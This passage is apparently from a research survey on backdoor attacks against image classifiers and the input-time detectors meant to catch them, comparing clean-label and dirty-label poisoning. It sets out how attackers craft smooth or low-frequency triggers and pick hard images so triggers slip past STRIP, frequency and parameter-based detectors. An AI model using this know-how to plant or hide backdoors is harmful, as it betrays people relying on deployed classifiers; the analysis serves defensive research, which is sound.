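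Training on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB together lowered the false rejection rate on Chinese signs to 61% before tuning. After tuning, it was 29%, slightly worse than with CIFAR-10 alone. The paper concludes that public data can replace the owner's data, but these error rates would make the detector unusable for a car that has to read signs.

If 100 of a million images carried a trigger, even the 2.3% false rejection rate on CIFAR-10 would mean about 23,000 false alarms for 98 real ones. An owner could use clean samples to set a stricter threshold for rejecting images, as with STRIP. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many triggers the detector would catch at a false rejection rate of 1% or less.

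### Smooth triggers

This detector works if the trigger adds fast variation that clean images lack and if the five alterations imitate that variation well enough. An attacker can break the first condition with a trigger that varies slowly, and Zeng and colleagues designed such a trigger themselves.

The obvious method, blurring an existing pattern, did not work well. Blurred random patches and natural pictures, used as triggers on CIFAR-10, had an average attack success rate of only 75.5%. Average accuracy on clean images fell to 76.3%, compared with 85.5% for a model without a backdoor.

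Their better method builds the trigger gradually, starting with a blank pattern and a classifier trained on clean data. For each image that the classifier does not yet assign to the target class, the method calculates the small change that would push the prediction towards that class, blurs it and adds it to the pattern. It repeats this until the pattern changes enough predictions. The resulting trigger has a spectrum much like a photograph's. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.25% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by only one percentage point.

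On German traffic signs, the frequency detector caught 55.3% of images with such a trigger, versus an average of 98.1% for the earlier triggers. Retraining the detector on images with the smooth trigger raised this to 85.5%. If half the test set was clean, the reported F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, imply that the false rejection rate rose only from about 11% to 13%. The attack success rate with the detector in place fell from 41.0% to 13.3%.

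On CIFAR-10, the retrained detector was 82.49% accurate on the smooth trigger. It also detected an average of 89.4% of images with blurred triggers that it had not seen. Retraining on an ordinary blurred pattern instead taught the detector to recognise only that pattern. Zeng and colleagues suggest that images with the optimised trigger are the hardest to tell from clean ones, so a detector that learns to separate the two also detects most other blurred triggers.

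These figures probably overstate how well retraining works against a real attacker. The detector scored 82.49% on a smooth trigger that was included in its training, and the triggers left out of training were the blurred patterns that produced weaker attacks. Zeng and colleagues did not test the harder case, in which the attacker reruns their algorithm to get a different smooth trigger. An owner can train the detector on many smooth triggers she generates herself, but she cannot know whether they resemble the attacker's.

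Other attackers have since targeted low frequencies directly. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, change only three frequencies, all from the lowest 18% of the cosine spectrum. They choose the frequencies and the size of each change by simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes and needs no access to the victim's model. The search favours triggers that work well and change the spectrum little overall. Qiao and colleagues report that the triggered images pass frequency inspection. Low-frequency triggers also survive JPEG compression and blurring better than high-frequency ones.

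### FREAK: finding the frequencies the model relies on

A trigger that blends into an image's spectrum may still stand out in how the model uses that spectrum. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door!*, measured this use to design an attack. They added a faint wave of a single frequency to a batch of images, recorded the model's error rate, and repeated the test for every frequency. This gave them a map of the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive, and their attack, CYO, hides its trigger in those frequencies. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded 99.4% of the time.

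Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, used a similar idea for detection. Their detector, FREAK, works with the Fourier transform, a relative of the cosine transform that gives each frequency a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). It then looks at which magnitudes matter most to the prediction:

1. Run the model on the input and take the score of the predicted class before the model converts scores to probabilities.
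2. Calculate the gradient of this score with respect to each Fourier magnitude, which is how much the score would change if that magnitude changed slightly.
3. Mark the 5,000 frequencies with the largest gradients and count the marks in each region of the spectrum.
4. Compare these counts with the average for 32 clean images, using the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far the marks would have to move for the two patterns to match.
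5. Calculate how likely such a distance is under a normal distribution fitted to another 128 clean images. Reject the input if the logarithm of this likelihood is more than one standard deviation from its average for those images.

One gradient calculation covers every frequency, so FREAK does not have to alter the image and rerun the model for each one. In the traffic-sign example, the model might recognise a clean stop sign from the slow variation that makes up its shape and colour. If the trigger is a faint ripple, the score for "speed limit" should depend mostly on the ripple's frequency, and the marks will move to that frequency.

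FREAK therefore needs the model's parameters, which the detector of Zeng and colleagues does not, but it needs only 160 clean images and no imitation triggers. The detector of Zeng and colleagues may flag a harmless caption on a photograph, while FREAK should not if the model ignores the caption. FREAK can also flag a faint trigger that leaves little trace in the image, provided the model depends on it. But this reliance on the model's behavior gives FREAK the same weakness as the stability tests, since a trigger must strongly affect the prediction before it changes which frequencies matter most.

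Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK on ImageNet photographs, with 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images per attack.

| Attack | Trigger | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | One middle and one high frequency | 100% | 1.4% |
| CYO | The frequencies to which a clean model is most sensitive | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| BadNets | Small patch | 96.6% | 2.7% |
| FIBA | Low-frequency content from another picture | 90.2% | 5.3% |
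| Blended | Second picture laid faintly over the image | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 2.3% | 2.0% |

FREAK also did fairly well against SIG's wavy stripes. It assumes that the model uses different frequencies for triggered and clean images. Hammoud and colleagues attribute the lower detection rate for FIBA to an overlap in these frequencies, since a clean model also relies mainly on low ones. The assumption fails almost completely for WaNet, where the detection rate is barely higher than the false rejection rate. WaNet's warping moves the contents of a photograph slightly without adding a wave, so the model may still rely on much the same frequencies.

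The failure on blended triggers contrasts with the results of Zeng and colleagues, whose detector caught 96% of them on CIFAR-10 and 99% on German traffic signs. The datasets and triggers differ, so the gap does not establish which detector is better. But it suggests that a visible change to an image's spectrum and a change in the frequencies the model uses are separate signs of a trigger.

### Recent work on frequency screening

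Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, find the trigger's frequency by removing parts of the image. Their method needs only the model's predicted labels:

1. Shrink the image by a random factor, then enlarge it with a network trained to restore detail. If the model's label changes, treat the image as triggered and use the new label.
2. If the label stays the same, divide the Fourier spectrum into concentric rings, from slow to fast variation. Remove one ring at a time, rebuild the image and run the model on each version.
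3. If removing a ring changes the label, treat that ring as the trigger's location and use the label of the filtered image, after some sharpening. If several rings change it, prefer the fastest, because removing it does least harm to the picture.
4. If no ring changes the label, accept the original image as clean.

Lite-BD is designed to repair triggered images, but an owner who prefers to reject them can flag any image whose label changes when it loses detail or one band of frequencies. Like the detector NPDT, Lite-BD reverses the usual stability test by treating a changed prediction as suspicious. It relies on the trigger failing under this treatment and on clean images keeping their labels.

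Lite-BD cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 99.9% to 7.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 20.0% on German traffic signs. Against an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger, it cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 1.6%, while two methods that rebuild images with diffusion models left the rate at 40.0% and 74.8%. Lite-BD took 0.12 seconds per image for this trigger and 0.02 for a patch, which suggests that shrinking the image usually failed to remove the smooth trigger and that filtering then removed it. On German traffic signs, the patch attack still succeeded 54% of the time after treatment.

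Miah and Bi do not report a false rejection rate, but their results imply a minimum. Lite-BD returns the original image unless a label changes, so any accuracy lost on clean images must come from false alarms, where a clean image's label changed. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10, so at least 5% of clean images raised a false alarm. The same calculation gives at least 11% on German traffic signs and 20% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). These figures are for the version of Lite-BD with the lowest average attack success. With another enlarging network, the minimum was about 3% on the traffic signs, but attacks succeeded more often.

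*3S-Attack* (2025), a paper on an attack designed to be hard to see in both the pixels and the spectrum, describes another defence, which clusters samples by their frequency responses. This defence doesn't require knowledge of the trigger's shape or the target class, but it assumes that triggered samples resemble one another and differ from clean ones. It also requires enough triggered samples to form a cluster, which is more realistic for a poisoned training set than for a firewall that may receive one triggered image in 10,000.

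*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) trained a frequency detector on images from the same attack it was tested against, an advantage that no firewall's owner has. The detector was a linear classifier that used the logarithms of the Fourier magnitudes. Against a version of FTrojan adapted to survive compression, its balanced accuracy (the average of its detection rate and the share of clean images it accepted) was 58.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better against CAA, another attack built to withstand compression, especially when CAA used a coarse 2×2 pattern. But a detector trained on an 8×8 version of CAA was less effective against the 2×2 version and close to guessing against the adapted FTrojan.

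The paper notes that a more flexible detector might do better. The six-layer network of Zeng and colleagues caught far more white squares than their linear classifier did, so the weakness may lie partly in the classifier. Even so, the paper's detector succeeded on a familiar pattern and failed on a different one, which matches what Zeng and colleagues found when they retrained their detector on a blurred trigger.

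## How dirty-label attacks shaped the detectors and their tests

One explanation for the claim that clean-label attacks often pass STRIP and the frequency detectors is that researchers built these detectors around dirty-label attacks. This is largely true in the sense that the designers took their assumptions and test cases from dirty-label attacks, but the detectors do not look for wrong labels. If they did, they would miss every clean-label attack. Detectors tested mostly on dirty-label attacks might still catch many clean-label ones.

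### Firewalls do not see the attacker's labels

An image that reaches a deployed model has no label, and the firewall's owner never sees the training set. Gao and colleagues point out that STRIP, unlike SentiNet, does not need the true classes of the clean images it uses. Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector needs only the image being checked.

Some input-time detectors, such as SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, can use the labels of the owner's clean images, but those labels don't reveal how the attacker labelled the poisoned examples.

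An owner could also check whether the picture matches the predicted class, but this would work equally well against dirty-label and clean-label attacks. A stop sign with the trigger that the model classifies as "speed limit" fails the check however the attacker planted the backdoor.

### Who trains the model

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for a customer who lacks the computing power or expertise to train a network and pays a supplier to do it. The supplier is the attacker, who controls the training and returns a model with a backdoor. Gao and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that the attacker would also hand over the poisoned data.

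Such a supplier has no reason to keep the labels correct, because the customer cannot check them against the images and a clean-label attack would require poisoning many more examples.

Most later designers also assumed an untrusted supplier. SCALE-UP and TeCo are for customers of online services, and IBD-PSC is for someone who downloads a model from a third party. Zeng and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training data and the model, and can either poison the data or change the model's parameters directly.

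Clean-label attacks suit an attacker who can only contribute images to data that someone else may label or inspect. A company that trains on contributed images has the training data, so it can check those images as well as screen inputs. For example, Hou and colleagues trained models on poisoned data and then used IBD-PSC to check the training images. The method flagged every poisoned image from three attacks, and models retrained without the flagged images had attack success rates below 0.5%.

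The two settings can overlap. An honest company might train on images from a malicious contributor and sell the model to a customer who never sees the data. This customer is in the position Gao and colleagues had in mind, but the backdoor may come from a clean-label attack. Their threat model explains why designers concentrated on dirty-label attacks, but it does not mean that users of input-time detectors can ignore clean-label ones.

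### Assumptions that come from relabelled images

Gao and colleagues focused on what they considered the most common attack, in which an input-agnostic trigger easily achieves a very high success rate. In their worked example, they relabel the poisoned digits, as in dirty-label attacks.

The theorem in *SCALE-UP* depends more directly on relabelling. It treats the model as classifying an input by its similarity to the training examples. The proof pairs each poisoned example with the clean image that the attacker made it from, so the two differ only in the trigger. A triggered input is then more similar to the poisoned example in each pair than to the clean image.

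This works for a dirty-label attack on the traffic-sign classifier. A stop sign with a sticker resembles the training images of stop signs with stickers, which are labelled "speed limit", more closely than it resembles plain stop signs. In a clean-label attack, however, all the training images with stickers show speed-limit signs. A stop sign with a sticker shares the sticker with those images, but it shares its shape and colour with plain stop signs, which are labelled "stop". The proof does not establish which similarity is greater, so the theorem gives no reason to expect SCALE-UP to work against clean-label attacks, though it does not show that SCALE-UP fails against them either.

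Liu and colleagues' explanation of TeCo also fits dirty-label attacks best. They suspect that triggers respond unevenly to image corruptions because the attacker trains the model towards two targets at once, keeping the original labels for clean images and giving triggered images the target label. In most clean-label attacks, a poisoned speed-limit sign has the same label it would have without its sticker, so the two targets do not conflict.

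Dirty-label attacks influenced the frequency detector through the five alterations that Zeng and colleagues modelled on known attacks. The white and coloured rectangles imitate pasted patches such as the BadNets square. The random noise resembles nearly invisible triggers, and the blend resembles the Hello Kitty attack. Only the random shadow has no obvious counterpart among the triggers they tested.

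These triggers became familiar through dirty-label attacks, but they don't require wrong labels. The Label-Consistent attack also uses a small patch, and Refool also blends in a second picture. The alterations therefore happen to cover some clean-label triggers, but no alteration closely resembles SIG's regular stripes.

### Which attacks the original tests included

The table sorts the attacks each paper used to test its own detector, including those in appendices. For the detector of Zeng and colleagues, which never queries a model, the entries show the kind of attack each trigger came from.

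| Detector | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP (2019) | Small and large patches, Hello Kitty overlay, several triggers at once, a trigger for chosen source classes, an attack that hides the entropy gap | None |
| Zeng and colleagues' detector (2021) | White square, patterned square, watermark, small natural picture, Hello Kitty blend, two nearly invisible triggers, generated facial feature, smooth trigger | None |
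| SCALE-UP (2023) | BadNets, PhysicalBA (a patch whose position and appearance vary), WaNet, SSBA | Label-Consistent, TUAP (an optimised pattern over the whole image) |
| TeCo (2023) | BadNets, Blended, low-frequency, input-aware, WaNet, LIRA, SSBA | Sleeper Agent |
| FREAK (2023) | CYO, FTrojan, FIBA, BadNets, Blended, WaNet | SIG |
| IBD-PSC (2024) | BadNets, Blended, SSBA, PhysicalBA, input-aware, WaNet, TaCT (for chosen source classes), Adap-Patch (designed to evade detectors), BATT (a spatial transformation), BPP (coarser colours) | Label-Consistent, Narcissus |

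IBD-PSC's designers also tested SRA, which changes part of a finished network directly. It has no poisoned examples, so neither term applies.

Four of the six papers include at least one clean-label attack, but most give these attacks little attention. Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on 68 combinations of dirty-label attack, dataset and network, but on only one with a clean-label attack. They did not report results for STRIP or the frequency detector in that test. Hou and colleagues use seven attacks in their main comparison, all dirty-label, and put the clean-label ones in an appendix. Zeng and colleagues cite the Hidden Trigger attack as an example of an inconspicuous trigger but do not test it.

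Sleeper Agent is also unusual among clean-label attacks because it imitates the training effect of relabelled images. A detector designed around dirty-label attacks therefore has a better chance of catching it than of catching an attack that adds a faint pattern to ordinary target-class images.

One of STRIP's tests included correctly labelled images with the trigger, but their purpose was to make the trigger work only on chosen source classes. The attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and leaves their labels correct, so the model learns to ignore it on those classes. In this test, the trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from the source classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. A clean-label attacker instead uses correctly labelled images of the target class to plant the trigger.

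The tests also favour strong attacks. *SCALE-UP* used enough poisoned examples to push every attack's success rate above 97%, including the two clean-label attacks. Hammoud and colleagues chose settings that gave their frequency attacks a success rate above 95%. These choices make it easier to see whether a detector responds to a working backdoor, but they leave out attackers who accept a lower success rate to avoid detection. *SCALE-UP* acknowledges that its detector may do much worse when an attack's success rate is low.

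### Benchmarks and poisoning rates

Public benchmarks include clean-label attacks. BackdoorBench started in 2022 with eight attacks, and two of them, Label-Consistent and SIG, are clean-label. Liu and colleagues took their training settings from BackdoorBench, but their main tests left out those two attacks and used the other six plus LIRA.

The usual poisoning rate also biases tests toward dirty-label attacks, though less obviously. Researchers often poison 10% of the training data, which Zeng and colleagues describe as standard. An ordinary clean-label attack alters existing images of a single target class, so it cannot poison more than that class's share of the data. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, a 10% rate would use every image in the target class. An average class holds about 2.3% of the images in the German traffic-sign dataset, and each class holds 0.5% in Tiny ImageNet.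 Liu and colleagues used a 10% rate throughout their main tests, which an ordinary clean-label attack could not have reached on most of their datasets.

By the same arithmetic, two of the clean-label results may not come from clean-label attacks. *SCALE-UP* reports a poisoning rate of 5–10% for every attack, including those on Tiny ImageNet. Hammoud and colleagues report 5% on ImageNet, where a class normally holds about 0.1% of the images. For clean-label attacks, these rates may be shares of the target class. If they are shares of the whole training set, some of the poisoned images must have come from other classes, so the attacks as run were not clean-label.

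Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 have only partly corrected the imbalance. *NCCR* included SIG and Refool alongside dirty-label attacks. Other recent work has moved to different kinds of model. BackdoorIDS, for example, protects vision encoders, which have no class labels, so the clean-label/dirty-label distinction does not directly apply. Adding more clean-label attacks would broaden the benchmarks, but each uses its own trigger, so a longer list cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the trigger.

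### How to isolate the effect of the labels

A fair comparison would keep the trigger the same and change only which images receive it and what labels they have:

1. Choose one dataset, network, target class and trigger. Fix the trigger's amplitude both in training and at test time.
2. For the dirty-label models, add the trigger to images from other classes and relabel them. For the clean-label models, add it to images of the target class and keep their labels.
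3. Adjust the number of poisoned examples until both groups of models have the same attack success rate. This will usually mean poisoning far fewer images for the dirty-label models.
4. Set each firewall's threshold from clean samples, with the same false rejection rate for every model. Measure the detection rate for all triggered inputs, then separately for those that fool the model.
5. Repeat the experiment with several random seeds, triggers and success rates.

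The third step is necessary because weak backdoors can be harder to detect even when the labels are wrong. *SCALE-UP* describes a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 whose success rate fell below 70% when the poisoning rate was reduced to 0.4%. The detector's AUROC stayed above 0.95 for triggered inputs that fooled the model, but for all triggered inputs the paper reports only that it was above 0.8. A similar drop for a clean-label attack with the same success rate would be little evidence that clean labels make attacks harder to detect.

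However, if correct labels make an attack easier to miss mainly because they weaken the trigger, matching the success rates removes some of the effect the comparison is meant to measure. Researchers should therefore also compare models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, which would measure the total effect of the labels. The comparison with matched success rates would then show how much of that effect remains when the attacks work equally often.

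The frequency detector of Zeng and colleagues gives identical images identical scores, so any difference between its results for clean-label and dirty-label attacks must come from the triggers or the images that carry them. FREAK also uses the model's gradients, so its scores for identical images could differ between models.

In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues retrained traffic-sign models so that the trigger moved each class to a different one instead of moving every class to a single target. STRIP's average AUROC over seven attacks fell from 0.69 to 0.39, while the frequency detector's average barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79.

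None of the six papers lists a pair of attacks that differ only in their labels. The closest pair is BadNets and Label-Consistent in *SCALE-UP*, which both use patches and have very high success rates. On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 0.989 for BadNets and 0.941 for Label-Consistent. But Label-Consistent also alters the natural features of its poisoned images, and the researchers chose a target class at random for each attack, so the small gap may be unrelated to the labels. A controlled comparison should be feasible, since the Narcissus paper used the same kind of patch in both a dirty-label and a clean-label attack.

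## Why correct labels can leave a trigger too weak for perturbation tests

No published comparison varies only the labels, so the claim that perturbation tests miss clean-label attacks rests mainly on an argument about training:

1. A perturbation test flags an input only if the prediction survives a change that would alter it for a clean input.
2. The prediction survives only if the trigger far outweighs the rest of the input.
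3. Dirty-label training makes the trigger that strong, because nothing else in the image explains the wrong label.
4. Clean-label training does not, because the image already explains its label.

If these premises are true, a clean-label trigger can be strong enough to change a prediction but too weak to maintain the change when the detector perturbs the input. The first premise describes how STRIP, SentiNet, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC work, though TeCo only partly fits it. The other premises depend on what networks learn, and can be wrong for a particular attack.

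### An example with ten classes

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has ten classes and calculates a score, called a logit, for each one. It converts the logits z₁, …, z₁₀ into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

In this invented model, the evidence for each class adds up. A sign adds 4 to the logit of its own class and 0 to the others. The trigger adds a fixed amount to the logit of the target class, "speed limit". Blending two images halves each image's contribution.

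The model gives a clean stop sign a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9) = 0.86 for "stop". If STRIP blends it with a warning sign, "stop" and "warning" each have a logit of 2 and the other eight classes have a logit of 0. Each of these two classes then has a probability of 0.32, and the entropy is 2.64 bits out of a maximum of 3.32.

A trigger worth 20 still contributes 10 after blending, far more than the 2 from each sign. A trigger worth 6 also outweighs an unblended stop sign, 6 to 4, but after blending it leads by only 3 to 2.

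| Trigger's contribution | Probability of "speed limit" before blending | Probability after blending | Entropy after blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.64 bits |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 2.29 bits |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.57 bits |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.87 | 0.87 bits |
| 20 | Over 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.01 bits |

All four triggers make the model classify every stop sign as "speed limit", so each has an attack success rate of 100%. Their entropies still differ widely because STRIP's score depends on how strongly the model favors "speed limit" over the other classes, which the success rate doesn't measure.

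Suppose the clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 bits, as in one of the CIFAR-10 experiments by Gao and colleagues. The threshold for a 1% false rejection rate is then 2.64 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 1.94 bits, so STRIP accepts the trigger worth 6 and rejects the others. The trigger has to be worth more than 4 to override a stop sign and less than about 7 to get past STRIP, so the range in which an attack can both work and escape detection is fairly narrow.

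The example explains how a trigger can escape STRIP better than it explains how one can escape a test that uses only predicted labels. With the trigger worth 6, "speed limit" is still the most likely class after blending, so the label does not change. Real images vary more than these, however. An unusually clear overlaid sign worth 7 would contribute 3.5 to the blend, more than the trigger's 3, and the label would change.

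### How labels affect the trigger's strength

In the same model, a wrong label tends to produce a stronger trigger. The loss on one training example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. If T is the trigger's contribution, the slope of the loss with respect to T is −(1 − p). Training therefore strengthens the trigger quickly when the model gets the label wrong and slowly when it already gets the label right.

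If a stop sign with a yellow sticker is labelled "speed limit", a model that hasn't yet learned anything about the sticker gives that label a probability p of 0.016, so 1 − p is 0.98. If the sticker is on a real speed-limit sign, p is already 0.86 and 1 − p is 0.14. The push towards relying on the sticker is proportional to 1 − p, so it is about seven times weaker when the label is correct.

The sticker also needs less strength to finish the job. Suppose training continues until the model gives the poisoned example's label a probability of 0.99. For the mislabelled stop sign, this requires

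e^T / (e^T + e⁴ + 8) = 0.99, so T ≈ 8.7.

For the genuine speed-limit sign, it requires

e^(4+T) / (e^(4+T) + 9) = 0.99, so T ≈ 2.8.

A sticker with a strength of 8.7 overrides a stop sign, but one with a strength of 2.8 cannot. The stronger sticker's entropy after blending is about 1.3 bits, which STRIP would reject.

This calculation assumes that the model can already recognise signs when it starts to learn the sticker. A real network learns both at once, so a trigger that is easier to learn than the signs may become strong early in training even if every label is correct.

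The calculation also suggests that the sticker's strength depends on how well the model can predict the label from the rest of the image, not on whether a person would call the label correct. A speed-limit sign so badly lit that it is worth only 1 to its own class would need a sticker worth about 5.8, which is enough to override a stop sign but too little for STRIP to detect. The Label-Consistent attack goes further by altering target-class images until a model confuses them with another class. If an altered speed-limit sign is worth 4 to "warning" and nothing to "speed limit", the sticker has to be worth 8.7, exactly as in the dirty-label case.

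Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, tested the effect of such difficult images directly. They asked why dirty-label attacks are more effective, and concluded that a model relies on the trigger when the rest of the image looks unlike its class. A clean-label attacker can find such images within the target class:

1. Run every target-class image through a pretrained network to get a list of features.
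2. For each image, find the k most similar images in the class and average its distance from them, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the features.
3. Add the trigger to the images with the largest average distances.

On CIFAR-10, an attack that added the BadNets patch to 5% of the target class, or 250 images, succeeded 30.8% of the time when the images were chosen at random. With difficult images, it succeeded 86.2% or 90.0% of the time, depending on the pretrained network. The best selection also raised the success rate of SIG's wavy stripes from 50.3% to 81.7%, and that of a blended picture from 28.9% to 47.7%.

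Each comparison kept the trigger, the labels and the number of poisoned images the same, so the choice of images must explain the difference. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism. It also means that correct labels do not guarantee a weak trigger, since an attacker can choose images whose features predict their labels poorly.

### Success rates with wrong and correct labels

Several papers have planted the same kind of trigger with both correct and incorrect labels, including the Narcissus paper (Zeng and colleagues) and *DFB* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a clean-label attack that needs no access to the victim's training data. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) did so in a harder version of the task, where every class has its own patch and can be the target.

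| Trigger | Dataset | Amount poisoned | Success with wrong labels | Success with correct labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | CIFAR-10 | 25 images | 88.1% | 2.6% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Blended picture | CIFAR-10 | 25 images | 78.0% | 1.4% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Smooth pattern | CIFAR-10 | 400 images | 90.1% | 12.7% | Zeng and colleagues |
| BadNets patch | CIFAR-10 | 50 images | 93.7% | 0.4% | Ma and colleagues |
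| BadNets patch | Chinese traffic signs | 20 images | 41.3% | 1.9% | Ma and colleagues |
| One patch per class | CIFAR-10 | 10% of images | 99.6% | 10.8% | Huang and colleagues |
| One patch per class | German traffic signs | 10% of images | 94.3% | 0.03% | Huang and colleagues |

Correct labels made the trigger far less effective in every row, and poisoning more data did not close the gap. In the last experiment, with half of CIFAR-10 poisoned and every label correct, the patches succeeded only 23.5% of the time.

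These results support the premise that a correct label leaves the trigger weak, but they do not show that a firewall would miss a working attack. A success rate of 2.6% is not much above the 0.4% that Zeng and colleagues measured for a model with no backdoor. In the ten-class example, such a trigger would be worth less than 4. It rarely changes a prediction, so a firewall has little to detect.

To make a weak trigger work, the attacker can poison more images, choose difficult ones, design a better pattern or strengthen the trigger at test time. Each of these strengthens the trigger's effect, which would make the trigger detectable again if it became strong enough. If this argument is right, only some clean-label attacks will escape detection, depending on how much the attacker strengthens the trigger.

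### Fainter traces in the model

If correct labels leave a weaker backdoor, they might also leave a fainter mark on the model's parameters. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) looked for such marks with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model without retraining it. For each class, they train an adapter to push the model towards that class. A backdoor should make this easy for the target class, so that class's adapter should be small compared with the existing parameters and closely aligned with them. Each class's score is its adapter's alignment minus the adapter's size, with both on a common scale.

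The method ranked the true target class first in 86.7% of models with a dirty-label backdoor when the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data. It did much worse on Narcissus. Arazzi and Nocera tested it on four CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, once using clean images and once using synthetic ones. In both tests, it picked the wrong class for three of the four models.

This is only indirect evidence about trigger strength. The Narcissus triggers left a faint mark on the parameters but succeeded nearly 100% of the time on all four models, and Arazzi and Nocera stress that the size of the mark need not match the effect on predictions. The amount of poisoning may also matter. The full method, which considers several candidate classes when the two tests disagree, found 96% of dirty-label targets at a poisoning rate of 20% but only 42% at 1%. Narcissus is also just one clean-label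 attack, with a trigger designed to resemble natural features of the target class.

### Detection results for clean-label attacks

The evidence that best fits this argument comes from tests of IBD-PSC, a detector that scales up a model's parameters and checks whether the prediction changes. Yang and colleagues tested it against their Checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10 and IN-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

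| Dataset | Attack success rate | Triggered images rejected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 2.7% | 5.15% |
| IN-100 | 83.8% | 1.5% | 1.98% |

On both datasets, IBD-PSC rejected a smaller share of triggered images than of clean ones. Yang and colleagues also plotted the model's confidence in its original prediction as IBD-PSC scaled more layers. On CIFAR-10, this confidence changed similarly for triggered and clean images. The trigger was strong enough to determine the original prediction but did not make that prediction unusually stable, as the argument implies.

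The trigger's size does not explain the failure, because Hou and colleagues found that IBD-PSC worked well against dirty-label attacks that also change the whole image. However, Checkerboard differs from those attacks in its labels, its pattern and how little data it poisons. Yang and colleagues did not run IBD-PSC on a model trained with the same checkerboard but wrong labels, so the result does not show which of these differences explain the failure.

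Evidence about STRIP is weaker. Huang and colleagues tested it on their main attack, PPT. For each combination of image and target class, PPT uses a network trained on clean data to calculate a new, faint pattern of pixel changes that pushes the image towards that class. With correct labels and 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, PPT succeeded 92.2% of the time. STRIP's entropies for triggered images overlapped heavily with those for clean images on all four datasets in the paper.

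But the entropies also overlapped for the dirty-label version, which poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and succeeded 98.5% of the time, so correct labels cannot be the main reason STRIP failed. A more likely reason is that each pattern suits one particular image, and blending changes that image. Huang and colleagues show the entropies only as plots, without error rates, so we can't tell whether either version was slightly easier to detect.

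In *NCCR*, STRIP scores lower on SIG and Refool than on BadNets, which fits the argument that correct labels can weaken a trigger. But both attacks also spread a faint trigger across the image, as the dirty-label blended attack does, so some of their advantage over BadNets probably comes from the type of trigger.

Label-Consistent is the clearest evidence that STRIP can detect some clean-label attacks. In the *SCALE-UP* tests, STRIP detected Label-Consistent's visible patch almost as well as the BadNets patch, so correct labels alone do not protect an attack. This result fits the calculation for altered speed-limit signs, because Label-Consistent makes the image a poor predictor of its label and the model has to rely heavily on the patch.

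### When wrong labels do not produce a stable prediction

Dirty-label training does not always create a trigger strong enough for a perturbation test to detect. Gao and colleagues mislabelled poisoned images from seven source classes as "horse", and the trigger nearly always worked on those classes but seldom on ships or trucks. They doubted that STRIP could detect such a class-specific trigger.

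The trigger has a strong effect only alongside certain image content. If the detector blends a triggered image of an aeroplane with an image of a ship, the ship's features may suppress the trigger's effect. The prediction can then become uncertain, even though the trigger easily determines it for the unblended image.

How much this helps the attacker should depend on the number of source classes. Suppose, in the ten-class example, that a trigger worth 20 fails completely when the overlaid image comes from a class outside the source and target classes. With seven source classes, it fails in two blends out of ten, and the average entropy is

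0.2 × 2.64 + 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 0.54 bits.

STRIP would still reject this input. But with one source class, the trigger fails in eight blends out of ten, and the average entropy rises to about 2.1 bits, above the threshold of 1.94, so the input would pass.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues had seven source classes, and their results are less one-sided than their conclusion suggests. They plotted the entropies of 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs, and the two distributions visibly differed. They note that a defender who has some triggered inputs could use this difference, especially by examining inputs with extremely low entropy. A firewall's owner does not have triggered inputs to compare against. The paper also gives no error rates for this test, so it is unclear how many triggered inputs an ordinary threshold would have missed.

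IBD-PSC can also fail against class-specific triggers, as Le and colleagues found, even though it never blends images.

Wrong labels can also fail to produce a useful trigger. Zeng and colleagues put the BadNets patch on three mislabelled images in PubFig, a dataset of 12,454 photographs of faces, and the attack never succeeded. With fifty mislabelled images in Tiny ImageNet, it succeeded 0.4% of the time. With so few examples, the model may have memorised the mislabelled pictures or failed to fit their labels. Dirty-label training forces the model to rely on the trigger only if there are enough poisoned examples to make the trigger the easiest explanation for the wrong labels.

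### When correct labels still produce a strong trigger

The choice of pattern can matter as much as the labels. Yang and colleagues compared eight patterns on CIFAR-10, always with 20 correctly labelled images and an amplitude of 10. The results for six of them were:

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.2% |
| Checkerboard with 2×2-pixel squares | 33.9% |
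| Horizontal stripes | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.0% |
| Checkerboard with one-pixel squares | 95.7% |

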